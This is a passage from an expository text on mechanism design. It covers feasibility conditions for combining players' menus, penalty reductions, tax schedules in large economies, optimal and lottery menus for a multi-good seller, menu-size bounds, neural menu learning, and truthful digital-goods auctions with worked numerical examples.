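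$$X = \{(0,0,0),\ (1,1,0),\ (1,0,1),\ (0,1,1)\}.$$

Any two of the three can have any combination of outcomes, because the third person's seat can make the total even. The condition therefore holds for every pair of players. But the full product has eight combinations, and four of them are infeasible. If a seat costs 10 dollars and all three value it at more than that, all three say yes and the firm cannot serve all of them. It has the same problem if only one says yes.

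Lotteries don't help, since no lottery can give all three a seat for certain. Checking larger groups wouldn't help either, unless the group included everyone. With $n$ customers and the same rule, any $n-1$ of them can have any combination of outcomes, and those outcomes determine the last customer's.

The correct condition involves all players at once. For any feasible outcomes $x^1, \dots, x^n$, one for each player, there must be a feasible $z$ with

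$$z \sim_i x^i \quad \text{for every player } i .$$

An equivalent condition is often easier to check: for any two feasible outcomes $x$ and $y$ and any player $i$, some feasible outcome gives $i$ their part of $x$ and everyone else their part of $y$. When this holds, the organiser can build any combination by starting from a feasible outcome and replacing one player's part at a time, because every step stays feasible. The canoe example fails this condition. Starting from $(0,0,0)$ and giving Ann the seat she has in $(1,1,0)$ leads to $(1,0,0)$, which is not feasible because its total is odd.

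The slip does not affect Ma and colleagues' algorithm. The outcome space in their model is a product, because each player can receive any list of probabilities between 0 and 1.

### One decision for everybody

The canoe firm can carry out half of all combinations of choices. Far fewer are feasible when the decision is shared, as with Schwartz and Wen's island bridge. If one resident picks "bridge" and another picks "no bridge", no global outcome matches both choices. So of the 1,024 combinations ten residents could make, only the two unanimous ones are feasible. Hammond's definition of feasibility requires public goods to be the same for practically everyone in the economy.

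Suppose the bridge costs 20 dollars to build and two residents, Ann and Ben, each value it at between 0 and 20 dollars. Charging each of them 10 dollars would cover the cost. But if Ann's value is 14 and Ben's is 7, she chooses the bridge and he chooses no bridge.

One way to coordinate the menus is to offer each resident the bridge for 10 dollars only if the other reports a value of at least 10, and otherwise to offer only "no bridge". The residents' choices then always agree, and their payments cover the cost. But if their values are 14 and 7, the bridge is not built, even though it is worth 21 dollars to them together and costs 20.

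Another way is to charge Ann 20 minus Ben's report and charge Ben 20 minus Ann's. Ann wants the bridge if

$$t_A \ge 20 - t_B, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad t_A + t_B \ge 20 ,$$

and Ben's condition is the same. They agree whatever their values are, provided that the organiser treats ties the same way for both, and they get the bridge whenever it is worth its cost. This is a case of the surplus-maximising mechanism that Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, derives, in which each player pays for the loss that serving them imposes on everyone else. The weakness here is money. With values of 14 and 12, Ann pays 8 and Ben pays 6, so the organiser has to find the remaining 6 dollars elsewhere.

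### Costs and hard limits

The disc violates the product condition if the seller cannot obtain a second copy, because $(1,1)$ is then infeasible. If a workshop will press another disc for 9 dollars, $(1,1)$ is feasible at that extra cost.

Ma and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of commitment. A restriction is *weak* if the designer can promise in advance to carry out even the combinations they would rather avoid, and *strong* if they cannot. If a seller promises to supply whatever the buyers choose, and has the means to do so, every combination of choices becomes feasible again. Each buyer gets the menu entry they chose, though some sales may lose money.

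Hartline describes both situations with a cost function $c(x)$, so that the seller's profit is

$$\sum_i p_i - c(x).$$

A hard limit is the special case in which the cost is either zero or infinite. For the single disc,

$$c(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \sum_i x_i \le 1, \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Hartline's example of a finite cost is a live video stream. The provider leases network links and pays for each link once, however many viewers it serves. Suppose the link into town costs 10 dollars, and the last stretches to Ann's and Ben's homes cost 2 and 3. Serving Ann alone then costs 12, Ben alone 13, and both 15. All four combinations are feasible, so the provider can deliver whatever Ann and Ben choose from any menus. But if each viewer pays 8, the provider makes a dollar when both subscribe and loses 4 when only Ann does. A product outcome space guarantees that the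 players' choices can be delivered together, but the seller still can't treat their prices as independent.

The cost notation also covers limits other than scarcity. The disc is *downward-closed*, meaning that if the seller can serve a group of players, they can serve any part of that group. The bridge is not downward-closed, because no resident can be left out once it is built, and neither are the canoes. *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) notes that costs of zero and infinity can also represent such public goods. The difference matters when repairing menus that lead to incompatible choices. A high enough price stops buyers from choosing the disc and so prevents overselling, but raising the price of the bridge for Ann alone may create a disagreement where there was none.

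### What a penalty can guarantee

A designer can replace even a hard limit with a penalty by treating every combination in the product as possible and subtracting the penalty from their objective whenever the outcome is outside the true feasible set $X$. Ma and colleagues credit this reduction to Hartline and Karlin's (2007) textbook chapter, *Profit Maximization in Mechanism Design*, and describe it as a way to give any mechanism design problem a product outcome space.

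With an infinite penalty for leaving $X$, the two problems have the same solutions, except possibly at type profiles that have probability zero. Suppose some truthful mechanism always stays within $X$ and gives the designer a finite average result. A mechanism that leaves $X$ with positive probability has an average result of minus infinity, so it cannot be optimal. The designer could leave $X$ at profiles with probability zero without changing the average, but menu compatibility requires feasible choices for every profile.

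The reduction also leaves the designer with the hard part of the work, which is finding menus that fit together. It only moves that requirement from the constraints into the objective.

A finite penalty for overselling guarantees less. Suppose a seller has one disc and two buyers, Ann and Ben, who each independently value it at 14 or 7 dollars with equal probability. A buyer who is indifferent buys. The seller can earn at most 10.50 dollars on average without ever overselling, for example by offering the disc to Ann at 14 dollars and then to Ben at 14 dollars only if Ann's value is 7. If the seller offered it to both at 14 dollars, they would earn 14 dollars on average but oversell a quarter of the time.

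With a penalty of 8 dollars for each oversale, the reckless offer scores $14 - 8/4 = 12$, which is more than 10.50, so a designer who maximises the penalised objective would choose to oversell. The designer would avoid selling more than the single disc only if the penalty were above 14 dollars.

There is a general bound. Let $F$ be the best average revenue within the limit, $R$ the best average revenue if supply were unlimited, and $\lambda$ the penalty. If the best mechanism under the penalty breaks the limit with probability $q$, its score is at most $R - \lambda q$. It must also be at least $F$, since the designer could have stayed within the limit. Hence

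$$q \le \frac{R - F}{\lambda}.$$

In the example, $R$ is 14 and $F$ is 10.50, so a penalty of 35 dollars limits the probability of overselling to 10 per cent, and a penalty of 350 dollars limits it to 1 per cent. The true probability is zero at both penalties, but in a larger problem the designer may not know how large a penalty is enough. The bound also assumes that the designer has found the best mechanism, and a computer search may not find it.

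Ma and colleagues therefore describe their model with a penalty as only an approximation to auctions with one unit of each good. Wang and colleagues penalise colliding choices while training their neural network. This makes over-allocation much rarer but doesn't eliminate it, so they adjust the prices afterwards. Even rare over-allocation matters for incentives, because if Ann might not receive the entry she chose, she no longer faces the menu the seller described, and the proof that honesty is best for her no longer applies.

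### Large populations

A limit on the total is easier to respect when each choice has little effect on that total. In the example with one disc and two buyers, each of whom accepts with probability one half, the seller oversells a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that there are a million buyers and 500,000 discs, and the seller sets a price that each buyer independently accepts with probability 0.498. The expected number of sales is 498,000, with a standard deviation of about 500. Demand then exceeds supply about three times in 100,000, and about 2,000 discs go unsold on average. Every buyer faces the same fixed price, so no buyer's menu depends on anyone else's report.

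This calculation requires the seller to know how demand is distributed. It also requires buyers to choose independently, because a fashion that made everyone want the disc at once would exhaust the reserve.

Taxes raise the same issue, since a government cannot hand out more than it collects. Suppose it taxes income at 30 per cent and pays everyone an equal grant. If the average income is 40,000 dollars, a grant of 12,000 balances the budget. If Ann decides to earn 10,000 less, she pays 3,000 less in tax. The grant then has to fall by 0.3 cents if there are a million taxpayers, but by 1,500 dollars if there are only two, in which case Ann's own choice noticeably changes her menu.

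Economists idealise a large population as a continuum, in which each individual has no weight. Under Hammond's resource constraint for this case, people must on average receive exactly as much as they contribute, or no more than they contribute if they can throw surplus goods away. Since no individual report can alter the distribution of characteristics, the government can work out, for each distribution, a schedule from which everyone can choose freely and the average of their choices will satisfy the constraint.

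The feasible set is still not a product of the players' individual choice sets, because if everyone chose to consume a lot and produce nothing, there would be nothing to consume. The schedule coordinates the choices, which is possible because it depends on a statistic that no single player can change.

Competitive markets work in the same way when prices balance supply and demand and no trader is large enough to influence them. According to Hammond's summary in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*, the 1979 paper on the taxation principle starts from this case and extends it to every mechanism that is truthful for individuals in such an economy. The paper also gives conditions under which the competitive market without lump-sum transfers is the only such mechanism with satisfactory efficiency properties.

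The budget balances only if people choose the entries on which the government based its calculation. A direct mechanism assigns complete bundles of work, saving and consumption, but a real tax system lets people decide on each separately, so they may put together a bundle that the mechanism assigns to nobody. Hammond's construction rules this out by leaving such bundles off the menu. Renes and Zoutman (2014), in *When a Price is Enough*, ask when a government can rely on suitable marginal tax rates instead of these prohibitions.

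One of their answers applies when the intended allocation is *Pareto efficient* given the government's limited information, meaning that the government cannot make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If a taxpayer could gain from an unintended bundle, then under some conditions on the tax schedule, there would be a bundle that benefits the taxpayer without reducing tax revenue. If the taxpayer's choice affects nobody else, this would contradict Pareto efficiency. So no taxpayer can gain from an unintended bundle, and the right tax rates are enough. Outside the cases they identify, the government may also need quotas or bans.

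The continuum model hides a difficulty that arises in real, finite populations. Córdoba and Hammond (1998) explain in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* that in a continuum the allocation for one distribution of characteristics does not restrict the allocation for another, because no individual can turn one distribution into the other. In a finite economy each report shifts the distribution slightly, so the truthfulness inequalities link the allocations for different distributions. They cite a result by Barberà and Jackson that, under several natural conditions, the only truthful rules for exchanging goods restrict trade to fixed proportions. Such rules remain inefficient however many traders there are.

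Córdoba and Hammond avoid this problem by making one trader a "balancing agent", who absorbs whatever the others' choices leave over, wherever possible. The mechanism splits the remaining traders into two groups and sets each group's menu using only the other group's reports, so that people do not influence their own prices. Small transaction fees reduce demand, so the balancing agent is likely to end up with a surplus rather than a shortage. Córdoba and Hammond set the fees so that the total surplus grows with the population while the amount per person shrinks towards zero.

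In this mechanism the totals balance exactly, but truthfulness holds only in a weaker, approximate sense. As the population grows, the probability that honest reporting is everyone's best response to honest reporting by the others approaches one.

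## One buyer, several goods: the menu as a price list

With a single buyer, the product condition always holds, because there are no other players whose choices could conflict with the buyer's. By the taxation principle, designing a truthful mechanism therefore amounts to writing a price list.

In the standard model, the seller wants the highest average revenue and can supply one unit of each good at no cost. The seller knows the distribution of the buyer's values but not the values themselves. The buyer is *additive*, meaning a set of goods is worth the sum of their individual values.

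With one good, Myerson showed in 1981 that a single posted price is optimal. The earlier download menu, which offered a half chance of getting the program for 4 dollars and the program itself for 10, shows why lotteries don't help. The seller could get the same result by tossing a coin to choose between a posted price of 8 and one of 12. A buyer with a value between 8 and 12 buys only at 8, so they get the program half the time and pay 4 on average. A buyer with a higher value buys at either price and pays 10 on average. The menu therefore earns the average of what the two posted prices earn, so the better price earns at least as much as the menu. Every menu for one good is equivalent to a random choice among posted prices, but this is generally not true of menus for several goods.

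### Two goods with uniform values

Suppose the values of two goods, $v_1$ and $v_2$, are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 dollar. A type is then a point in the unit square, and the probability of a group of types is its area.

If the seller prices the goods separately, a price of $p$ earns $p(1-p)$ per good. This is highest at $p = 1/2$, where the two goods together earn 0.5.

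If the seller offers only the bundle of both goods at a price $b \le 1$, the types who decline form a triangle at the origin with area $b^2/2$. The revenue is

$$b\left(1 - \frac{b^2}{2}\right),$$

which is highest at $b = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.816$ and comes to about 0.544. Huang (2026), in *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions*, explains the advantage of bundling: pooling the values can make the buyer's total willingness to pay more predictable. Here the standard deviation is 58 per cent of the average for one good but only 41 per cent for the sum.

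The bundle loses buyers who want only one of the goods. Someone with values of 0.75 and 0 would pay 0.50 for the first good but won't pay 0.816 for both. The optimal menu keeps most of the benefit of bundling and also serves some of these buyers. It offers either good for $2/3$ and both for $(4-\sqrt{2})/3 \approx 0.862$, so a buyer of one good can add the other for $c = (2-\sqrt{2})/3 \approx 0.195$.

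The menu divides the square of types into four regions, with $v_1$ measured to the right and $v_2$ upwards:

- **Good 1 alone:** a rectangle in the lower right corner, where $v_1$ is at least $2/3$ and $v_2$ is below $c$. Its area is $c/3 \approx 0.065$.
- **Good 2 alone:** a rectangle of the same area in the upper left corner.
- **Nothing:** a square at the origin with sides of $2/3$, minus the corner above the diagonal line $v_1 + v_2 = 0.862$. The square has area $4/9$ and the missing corner $1/9$, which leaves $1/3$.
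- **Both goods:** the rest of the square, with an area of about 0.536.

The revenue is therefore

$$\frac{2}{3} \times 2 \times 0.0651 + 0.8619 \times 0.5365 \approx 0.0868 + 0.4624 = 0.549,$$

or exactly $(12 + 2\sqrt{2})/27$.

| Menu | Buys nothing | Buys one good | Buys both | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each good at 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.500 |
| Both at 0.816 | 33% | – | 67% | 0.544 |
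| Either at 0.667, both at 0.862 | 33% | 13% | 54% | 0.549 |

The optimal menu earns almost 10 per cent more than separate prices but less than 1 per cent more than the bundle alone.

The price of $2/3$ comes from a calculation that any shopkeeper could make. Chen and Gui (2025), in *A Tale of Two Monopolies*, treat the multiproduct seller's problem as one of *nonlinear pricing*, where the seller sets a price for every bundle and asks how revenue responds to small price changes. Suppose good 1 alone costs $p$, both goods cost $p + c$, and the seller raises only the price of good 1 alone by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. This has three effects:

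- Buyers who still take good 1 alone pay $\varepsilon$ more. Their region has area $c(1-p)$, so revenue rises by $c(1-p)\varepsilon$.
- Buyers with $v_1$ just above $p$ stop buying. They fill a strip of area $c\varepsilon$ and each paid $p$, so revenue falls by $cp\varepsilon$.
- Buyers with $v_2$ just below $c$ now prefer both goods. They fill a strip of area $(1-p)\varepsilon$ and each pays $c$ more, so revenue rises by $c(1-p)\varepsilon$.

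The total change is $c\varepsilon(2 - 3p)$, which is zero at $p = 2/3$ whatever the bundle costs. A shop that sold only good 1 would have no buyers who upgrade, and its best price would be $1/2$. The same calculation for the bundle price gives $9c^2 - 12c + 2 = 0$, and the root between 0 and $2/3$ is $(2-\sqrt{2})/3$.

This finds the best menu of its form but does not rule out that a menu with lotteries could earn more. Manelli and Vincent proved in 2006 that no menu earns more, with or without lotteries. Chen and Gui reach the same menu by applying their test to every bundle, including fractional ones that nobody buys at current prices. In an optimal menu, a small price cut on an unsold bundle cannot raise revenue either.

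### How a lottery can raise revenue

*Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2016) solves an example in which the seller does need a lottery. The buyer's values for the two goods are independent, with good 1 uniform between 4 and 16 dollars and good 2 uniform between 4 and 7. The optimal menu offers both goods for 12 dollars, or good 2 for certain plus a 50 per cent chance of good 1 for 8 dollars.

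A buyer who takes the lottery instead of the bundle saves 4 dollars and gives up half the value of good 1. Buyers who value good 1 at more than 8 therefore prefer the bundle. They all buy it, because good 2 is worth at least 4 to them, and they make up two thirds of all buyers. The remaining buyers take the lottery if $v_1/2 + v_2 \ge 8$. They are two ninths of all buyers, and the last ninth buy nothing. The revenue is

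$$12 \times \frac{2}{3} + 8 \times \frac{2}{9} \approx 9.78 .$$

The best menu without lotteries sells good 2 alone for about 5.50 and both goods for about 11.94, and earns about 9.70. Its cheaper entry leaves good 1 unsold, although every buyer values it at 4 dollars or more. Adding a half chance of good 1 lets the seller charge 2.50 more for that entry. Buyers who value good 1 highly still choose the bundle, because the half chance they would give up is worth more to them than the 4 dollars they would save. *The power of randomness in Bayesian optimal mechanism design* (2010) uses an example by Thanassoulis to illustrate the general point that lotteries give the seller more ways to charge different prices to buyers with different preferences.

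The gain in this example is less than 1 per cent. For a buyer who wants only one of several items, *Pricing Randomized Allocations* (2009) puts the gain below 10 per cent in every case Thanassoulis analysed. But when the values of the goods are correlated, there is no limit to how much a seller can lose by avoiding lotteries.

### Why some optimal menus are infinite

Daskalakis and colleagues also found distributions for which the optimal menu has infinitely many entries. Chen and Gui's approach helps explain why. They consider two goods whose values have a symmetric distribution with a density that does not fall too steeply. Every entry that buyers choose from an optimal menu then includes at least one good for certain. By symmetry, it is enough to look at buyers who value good 2 more than good 1. These buyers get good 2 for certain and good 1 with some probability $q$.

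All such buyers with the same $v_1$ agree on which entry is best, because every entry they consider includes good 2. They differ only in whether they buy, which they do if $v_2$ is above some cutoff. Chen and Gui calculate the cutoff that would maximize revenue if the seller could set it separately for each $v_1$. With uniform values, this cutoff is $2/3$ for every $v_1$.

These cutoffs depend on the lotteries in the menu, so the seller cannot choose them freely. If $v_1$ rises by one cent, an entry with a chance $q$ of good 1 becomes worth $q$ cents more, so the cutoff for $v_2$ falls by $q$ cents. The slope of the cutoff curve is therefore minus the probability of getting good 1. A flat cutoff means selling good 2 alone, and a sloping straight line means selling a single lottery. If the ideal cutoffs form a curve that falls more and more steeply, the seller can match it only by offering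 a different probability of good 1 at every point.

If the ideal curve falls less and less steeply, no menu can follow it, because buyers with a higher $v_1$ never choose a lower chance of good 1. The seller then replaces the curve with a straight line, and one probability is enough.

For an example of an infinite menu, suppose the values are independent with density proportional to $e^{-v}$ between 0 and 1. Chen and Gui's formula for the ideal cutoff $\zeta$ becomes

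$$\frac{\zeta}{1 - e^{\zeta - 1}} = 2 - v_1 .$$

The cutoff falls from about 0.625 at $v_1 = 0$ to 0.612 at $v_1 = 0.1$, while its slope steepens from $-0.132$ to $-0.141$. Just above $v_1 = 0.1$, the menu switches to selling both goods for about 0.714. The menu therefore contains every chance of getting good 1 between roughly 13.2 and 14.1 per cent, at prices between 0.625 and 0.626. It has infinitely many entries, but most are almost identical, so replacing those with a single lottery would cost the seller very little.

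Small changes in the distribution can greatly change the number of entries. In Chen and Gui's simulations with a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, the optimal menu is infinite when the peak is at 0 but needs no lotteries when the peak is higher. Wang and Tang (2018) prove in *Optimal mechanisms with simple menus* that at most four entries, including "nothing for 0 dollars", are enough when both densities are powers of the value, as the uniform density is. They also give a limit of six for a wider class that they say includes exponential densities, but that limit conflicts with the infinite menu above.

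### What a short menu can lose

*Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (Hart and Nisan, 2013) defines the *menu size* of a mechanism as the number of different outcomes it can produce, not counting "nothing for 0 dollars". The optimal menu for two uniform goods has size 3. A menu without lotteries for $k$ goods has size at most $2^k - 1$, one entry for each nonempty set of goods.

Hart and Nisan show that a menu with $m$ entries earns at most $m$ times as much as the best single price for the bundle of all the goods. At least one entry brings in $1/m$ or more of the menu's revenue. If the seller withdraws the others, everyone who chose that entry still chooses it. The seller can replace its contents with the whole bundle at the same price, which loses no buyers and may attract more.

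A small menu can come close to this limit. Suppose that with probability $10/11$ the buyer values only good 1, at 1 dollar, and with probability $1/11$ values only good 2, at 10 dollars. Selling the bundle for 1 dollar earns 1 dollar on average, and selling it for 10 dollars earns about 0.91. But a menu offering good 1 for 1 dollar and good 2 for 10 dollars earns about 0.91 from each good, for a total of 1.82. Replacing the 10 with a larger number, and adjusting the probabilities to match, brings the total as close to 2 as desired.

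Their main result allows the buyer's values for the goods to be correlated in any way. For any fixed menu size and any fraction, however small, some distribution of values makes every menu of that size earn less than that fraction of the optimal revenue. This holds even for two goods with values between 0 and 1. The result covers separate prices, bundle prices and all other menus without lotteries, since for two goods these have at most three entries. Allowing lotteries without allowing more entries would not remove the problem, so the length of the menu limits the seller.

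The extreme losses require values that differ enormously in scale. If both values are sure to lie between a positive minimum $L$ and a maximum $H$, Hart and Nisan show that a menu of size

$$m \ge \frac{K}{\varepsilon^5}\,\log^2\!\left(\frac{H}{L\varepsilon}\right)$$

can secure a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimal revenue for two goods, where $K$ is a constant. The required size grows slowly with the range of values. Squaring $H/L$, for instance, at most quadruples it.

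### Independent values

A seller can do much better with simple menus if the buyer's values for different goods are independent. In 2014, Babaioff, Immorlica, Lucier and Weinberg proved that the optimal revenue is then at most six times what the seller earns from the better of two menus, separate prices or a single bundle price. In 2026, a group at Google used an AI system called Cogentic to lower this factor to 3.52, and Huang lowered it to 2.645. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, lowered it to 2.5, which guarantees the seller at least 40 per cent of the optimum. They also constructed a case where the factor is 2.19, so no proof can raise the guarantee above about 46 per cent.

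Giannakopoulos and Hahn find that separate prices earn at least 78 per cent of the optimum for two goods whose values are independent and have the same distribution, and that no higher guarantee is possible. If the values are uniform, separate prices earn 91 per cent. Huang proves that a single bundle price earns at least half the optimum for any number of independent goods with *regular* value distributions. A distribution is regular if the revenue from a posted price is a concave function of the probability of sale, as it is for uniform values.

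These guarantees still leave a gap to the optimum, and Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan (2021), in *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation*, show that longer finite menus can make it as small as the seller likes. For every number of goods $n$ and every loss $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a menu size that secures a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimal revenue for all independent distributions, even if values have no upper limit. The required size is at most

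$$\left(\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(n)},$$

where $O(n)$ stands for at most a constant times $n$. The seller still has to tailor the entries and prices to the distribution, but the number of entries does not depend on it.

Babaioff and colleagues first choose a high threshold for the values. Because the values are independent, two of them rarely exceed it at once, and ignoring those cases costs little revenue. They then rewrite the menu so that only a few entries have high prices. Finally, they round the cheaper entries to a finite grid and adjust the prices slightly, so that buyers who were choosing expensive entries don't switch to cheap ones. Only the first step uses independence, and that step fails for correlated values, where the cases with two very high values may account for much of the revenue.

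The bound grows exponentially with the number of goods, $n$. For some distributions, the seller does need a menu whose size is exponential in $n$ to get within a fraction $1/n$ of the optimum. Nobody has settled whether a polynomial number of entries is enough for a fixed loss such as 1 per cent.

Menu size determines how much information the buyer has to send. If both sides know the menu, the buyer only has to name an entry, which takes about $\log_2$ of the menu size in bits, or 10 bits for a thousand entries. But menu size can be a poor measure of how hard a menu is to describe, because separate prices need only one number per good and still produce a very long menu. Babaioff and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving that, for any fixed $\varepsilon$, a menu of polynomial size can earn a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of what separate prices earn.

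### Learning a menu from examples

A seller who has examples of buyers' values can also search for a good menu by computer. RochetNet (Dütting and colleagues) and MenuNet (Shen and colleagues, 2019) are neural-network methods for a single buyer. In RochetNet, each menu entry lists a price and the buyer's probability of receiving each good. The computer adjusts these numbers to raise average revenue over the examples.

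A small price change can make a buyer's choice jump from one menu entry to another, which makes it hard to calculate useful adjustments to the menu. A common remedy is to spread each buyer's choice smoothly over the entries during training, with most of the weight on the ones the buyer prefers. After training, the menu is fixed and each buyer gets the entry they most prefer, so the mechanism is truthful even if poor training reduces the seller's revenue. Methods of this kind have rediscovered several menus known to be optimal.

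When the value of a set of goods can differ from the sum of the goods' separate values, a menu entry has to give more than each good's probability. Suppose an entry offers a left shoe and a right shoe, each with probability one half. If a coin toss decides whether the buyer gets both shoes or neither, they get a pair half the time, but if it decides which single shoe they get, they never get a pair. The entry therefore has to give a probability for every bundle, and 150 goods form $2^{150}$ bundles, too many to list.

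*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) avoids this list by giving each menu entry a small number of weighted starting points, usually eight. A neural network moves each starting point to a bundle, represented as a point whose coordinates are 1 for goods in the bundle and 0 for the others. The method first trains this movement, called a *flow*, to reach as many different bundles as possible, then keeps it fixed and adjusts the starting points, weights and prices to increase revenue. Calculating what an entry is worth to a buyer then usually requires a sum over only eight bundles.

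The published formula for this sum has a questionable step, which multiplies each weight by a factor describing how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the starting point. This is correct for the density of a spread-out distribution, but a single point keeps its probability wherever the flow takes it. Unless the software rescales the weights to add up to one, an entry may not be a lottery the seller could carry out, and the reported revenues would be unreliable.

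Wang and colleagues tested BundleFlow on simulated buyers from CATS, a standard collection of auction problems. With 50 to 150 goods, they report that it earned 11 to 41 per cent more revenue than the strongest competing method in each setting, and up to 2.23 times the revenue of weaker ones. With 50 or 100 goods, it trained in about 80 per cent less time than a version of RochetNet adapted to bundles. With only 10 goods, a menu can list every bundle, and BundleFlow earned 3 to 9 per cent less than the best menu of fixed bundles with learned prices.

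Wang and colleagues attribute much of BundleFlow's success to lotteries. When they allowed only one bundle per entry instead of two, revenue fell by as much as 53 per cent, from 589.50 to 278.82 in one test with 50 goods. But the restricted version could have offered all the goods together at a single price, which earned 319.06 in the same test. Because the search missed this better menu, at least part of the fall reflects a harder search rather than the value of lotteries to the seller.

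## Many buyers, unlimited copies: prices set from the other bids

To write a good menu for a single buyer, a seller must know something about that buyer's values in advance. With many buyers, the bids are evidence about demand, so the seller can set each buyer's price from what the others bid. The simplest case is the sale of *digital goods*, such as downloads or pay-per-view films, where each buyer wants one copy and extra copies cost the seller nothing. Any combination of buyers can have a copy, so by the product theorem the seller can compute each buyer's menu separately and still give every buyer what they choose.

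### Truthful auctions are take-it-or-leave-it offers

A bidder's local outcome is 0 or 1, and their report is a single number, the bid. In *Competitive Auctions*, Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues call an auction *bid-independent* if it computes each bidder's price from the other bids alone. A bidder who bids more than this price gets a copy and pays the price, while one who bids less gets nothing and pays nothing. If the bid equals the price, either outcome is allowed.

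The theorem concerns deterministic auctions, which use no randomness. It assumes that losers pay nothing, that winners never pay more than they bid, and that nobody receives money. Such an auction is truthful if and only if it is bid-independent.

The first half of the proof applies the earlier argument that menus make honesty optimal. Ann's bid cannot change her price, and if she bids honestly, she buys a copy if her value is above the price but not if it is below.

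For the other half, suppose the auction is truthful and hold the other bids fixed. If no bid wins Ann a copy, let her price be infinite. Otherwise, let $x$ be a winning bid and $p$ what she pays when she bids $x$.

- Every winning bid costs $p$, because in a truthful mechanism two reports that give the same outcome must cost the same.
- Every bid above $p$ wins. If some bid $y > p$ lost, a bidder with value $y$ would get 0 by honesty and $y - p$ by bidding $x$.
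- Every bid below $p$ loses, because winners never pay more than they bid.

The auction therefore amounts to offering Ann a copy at $p$, and $p$ depends only on the other bids.

This is the taxation principle for a menu with two entries, "nothing for 0 dollars" and "a copy for $p$ dollars". The seller only has to design a function for each bidder that turns the other bids into a price. For example, if each function returns the highest of the other bids, the seller is running the second-price auction, which sells only one copy unless the top bids tie.

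### How the obvious rule loses 90 per cent of the revenue

If the seller knew the distribution of values, they could ignore the bids and post the price with the highest average revenue. A seller who doesn't know it could offer each bidder the single price that would earn the most from the other bidders, a rule that seems just as sensible.

Suppose 10 bidders value a copy at 10 dollars and 90 value it at 1 dollar. A fixed price of 10 earns 100 dollars from ten sales, and a fixed price of 1 earns 100 dollars from a hundred sales. The rule gives the following offers:

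| Bidder's value | Other bids | Revenue from the others at 10 | Revenue from the others at 1 | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 tens, 90 ones | 90 | 99 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 tens, 89 ones | 100 | 99 | 10 |

The ten high bidders buy at 1 dollar and the ninety low bidders refuse to pay 10, so the seller earns 10 dollars. The auction is truthful and the seller can deliver every copy, but it offers each group the price that suits the other. Goldberg and colleagues give the general version, in which one in every $h$ bidders has value $h$ and the rest have value 1. The rule then earns only $1/h$ of what a fixed price would, and $h$ can be arbitrarily large.

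The rule fails only when the two prices are almost equally good. With 9 high bidders out of 100 it earns 100 dollars, and with 11 it earns 110, because the best price stays the same whichever bid is removed. If each of 100 bidders independently has the value 10 with probability one tenth, exactly ten of them do about 13 per cent of the time. With 10,000 bidders, the probability that exactly 1,000 do is only 1.3 per cent. Goldberg and colleagues find that the rule's revenue approaches the optimum in large markets if the values are independent draws from one distribution with an upper limit.

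Goldberg and colleagues prove that no better formula exists for a seller who cannot rely on that assumption, as long as the auction is deterministic and *symmetric*, meaning that it ignores the order of the bidders. Suppose that 100 bidders each bid 1 or 100 dollars. A bidder's price can then depend only on how many of the other bids are high. If the price is above 1 when no other bid is high, the seller earns nothing when everyone bids 1. Otherwise, let $k$ be the largest number of other high bids at which the price is still 1 or less, and suppose that $k+1$ bidders bid 100. Each of them faces $k$ other high bids, so they pay at most 1. Each low bidder faces $k+1$ other high bids, so their price is above 1 and they don't buy. The seller therefore earns at most $k+1$ dollars, while a fixed price of 100 would earn at least a hundred times as much.

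### Pricing each half from the other

To fix this, the seller tosses a coin for each bidder to split them into two groups, finds the best single price for each group, and offers that price to the other group. Goldberg, Hartline and Wright introduced this random-sampling auction in 2001.

A bidder's price comes only from bids in the opposite group. Their own bid affects neither that price nor the coin tosses, so their menu is still independent of their report. Once the coins are tossed, the auction is an ordinary bid-independent one, and an honest bid is best even for a bidder who knows the results. Auctions with this property are usually called *universally truthful*. *Optimal Bi-Valued Auctions* (2011) contrasts this property with truthfulness *in expectation*, where an honest bid is best only on average over the random choices.

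In the example, suppose one group has 6 high and 44 low bidders, and the other has 4 high and 46 low. The best price for the first group is 10 dollars, which would earn 60 dollars there, compared with 50 at a price of 1. The best price for the second group is 1 dollar, which would earn 50 dollars, compared with 40 at a price of 10. After the swap, all 50 bidders in the first group pay 1 dollar each and the 4 high bidders in the second group pay 10 dollars each, for a total of 90 dollars.

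More generally, suppose the first group contains $a$ of the high bidders and $l$ of the low ones. Its best price is 10 if $10a > a + l$, and the best price for the second group is then 1. The seller earns $10(10-a)$ from the second group and $a + l$ from the first, or $100 - (9a - l)$ altogether. The opposite case works the same way, so the revenue is always

$$100 - |9a - l| .$$

This averages about 88 dollars. It can still fall to 10, but only if the coins put all the high bidders in one group and all the low bidders in the other.

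### The competitive ratio

To compare auctions without assuming a distribution, theorists ask what share of some benchmark an auction earns on the worst possible bids. The natural benchmark is the revenue of the best single price, chosen with full knowledge of the bids. If $b_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest bid, this is

$$F(b) = \max_{k \ge 1} \; k\, b_{(k)} .$$

But no truthful auction can guarantee a fixed share of $F$, because one bidder's value may be far above all the others. Suppose a seller wants to guarantee a tenth of $F$ with two bidders, the first of whom has a value of 1. The second bidder's price may be random, but it cannot depend on that bidder's own bid, so there is some $h \geq 1$ that the price exceeds with probability at most 1/20. If the second bidder's value is $40h$, the seller earns on average at most $2h$ from prices above $h$, $h$ from other prices, and 1 from the first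 bidder. The total is at most $4h$, which is a tenth of $F$, and a larger value for the second bidder would push the share below a tenth.

Goldberg and colleagues therefore use the best single price that sells at least two copies,

$$F^{(2)}(b) = \max_{k \ge 2} \; k\, b_{(k)} .$$

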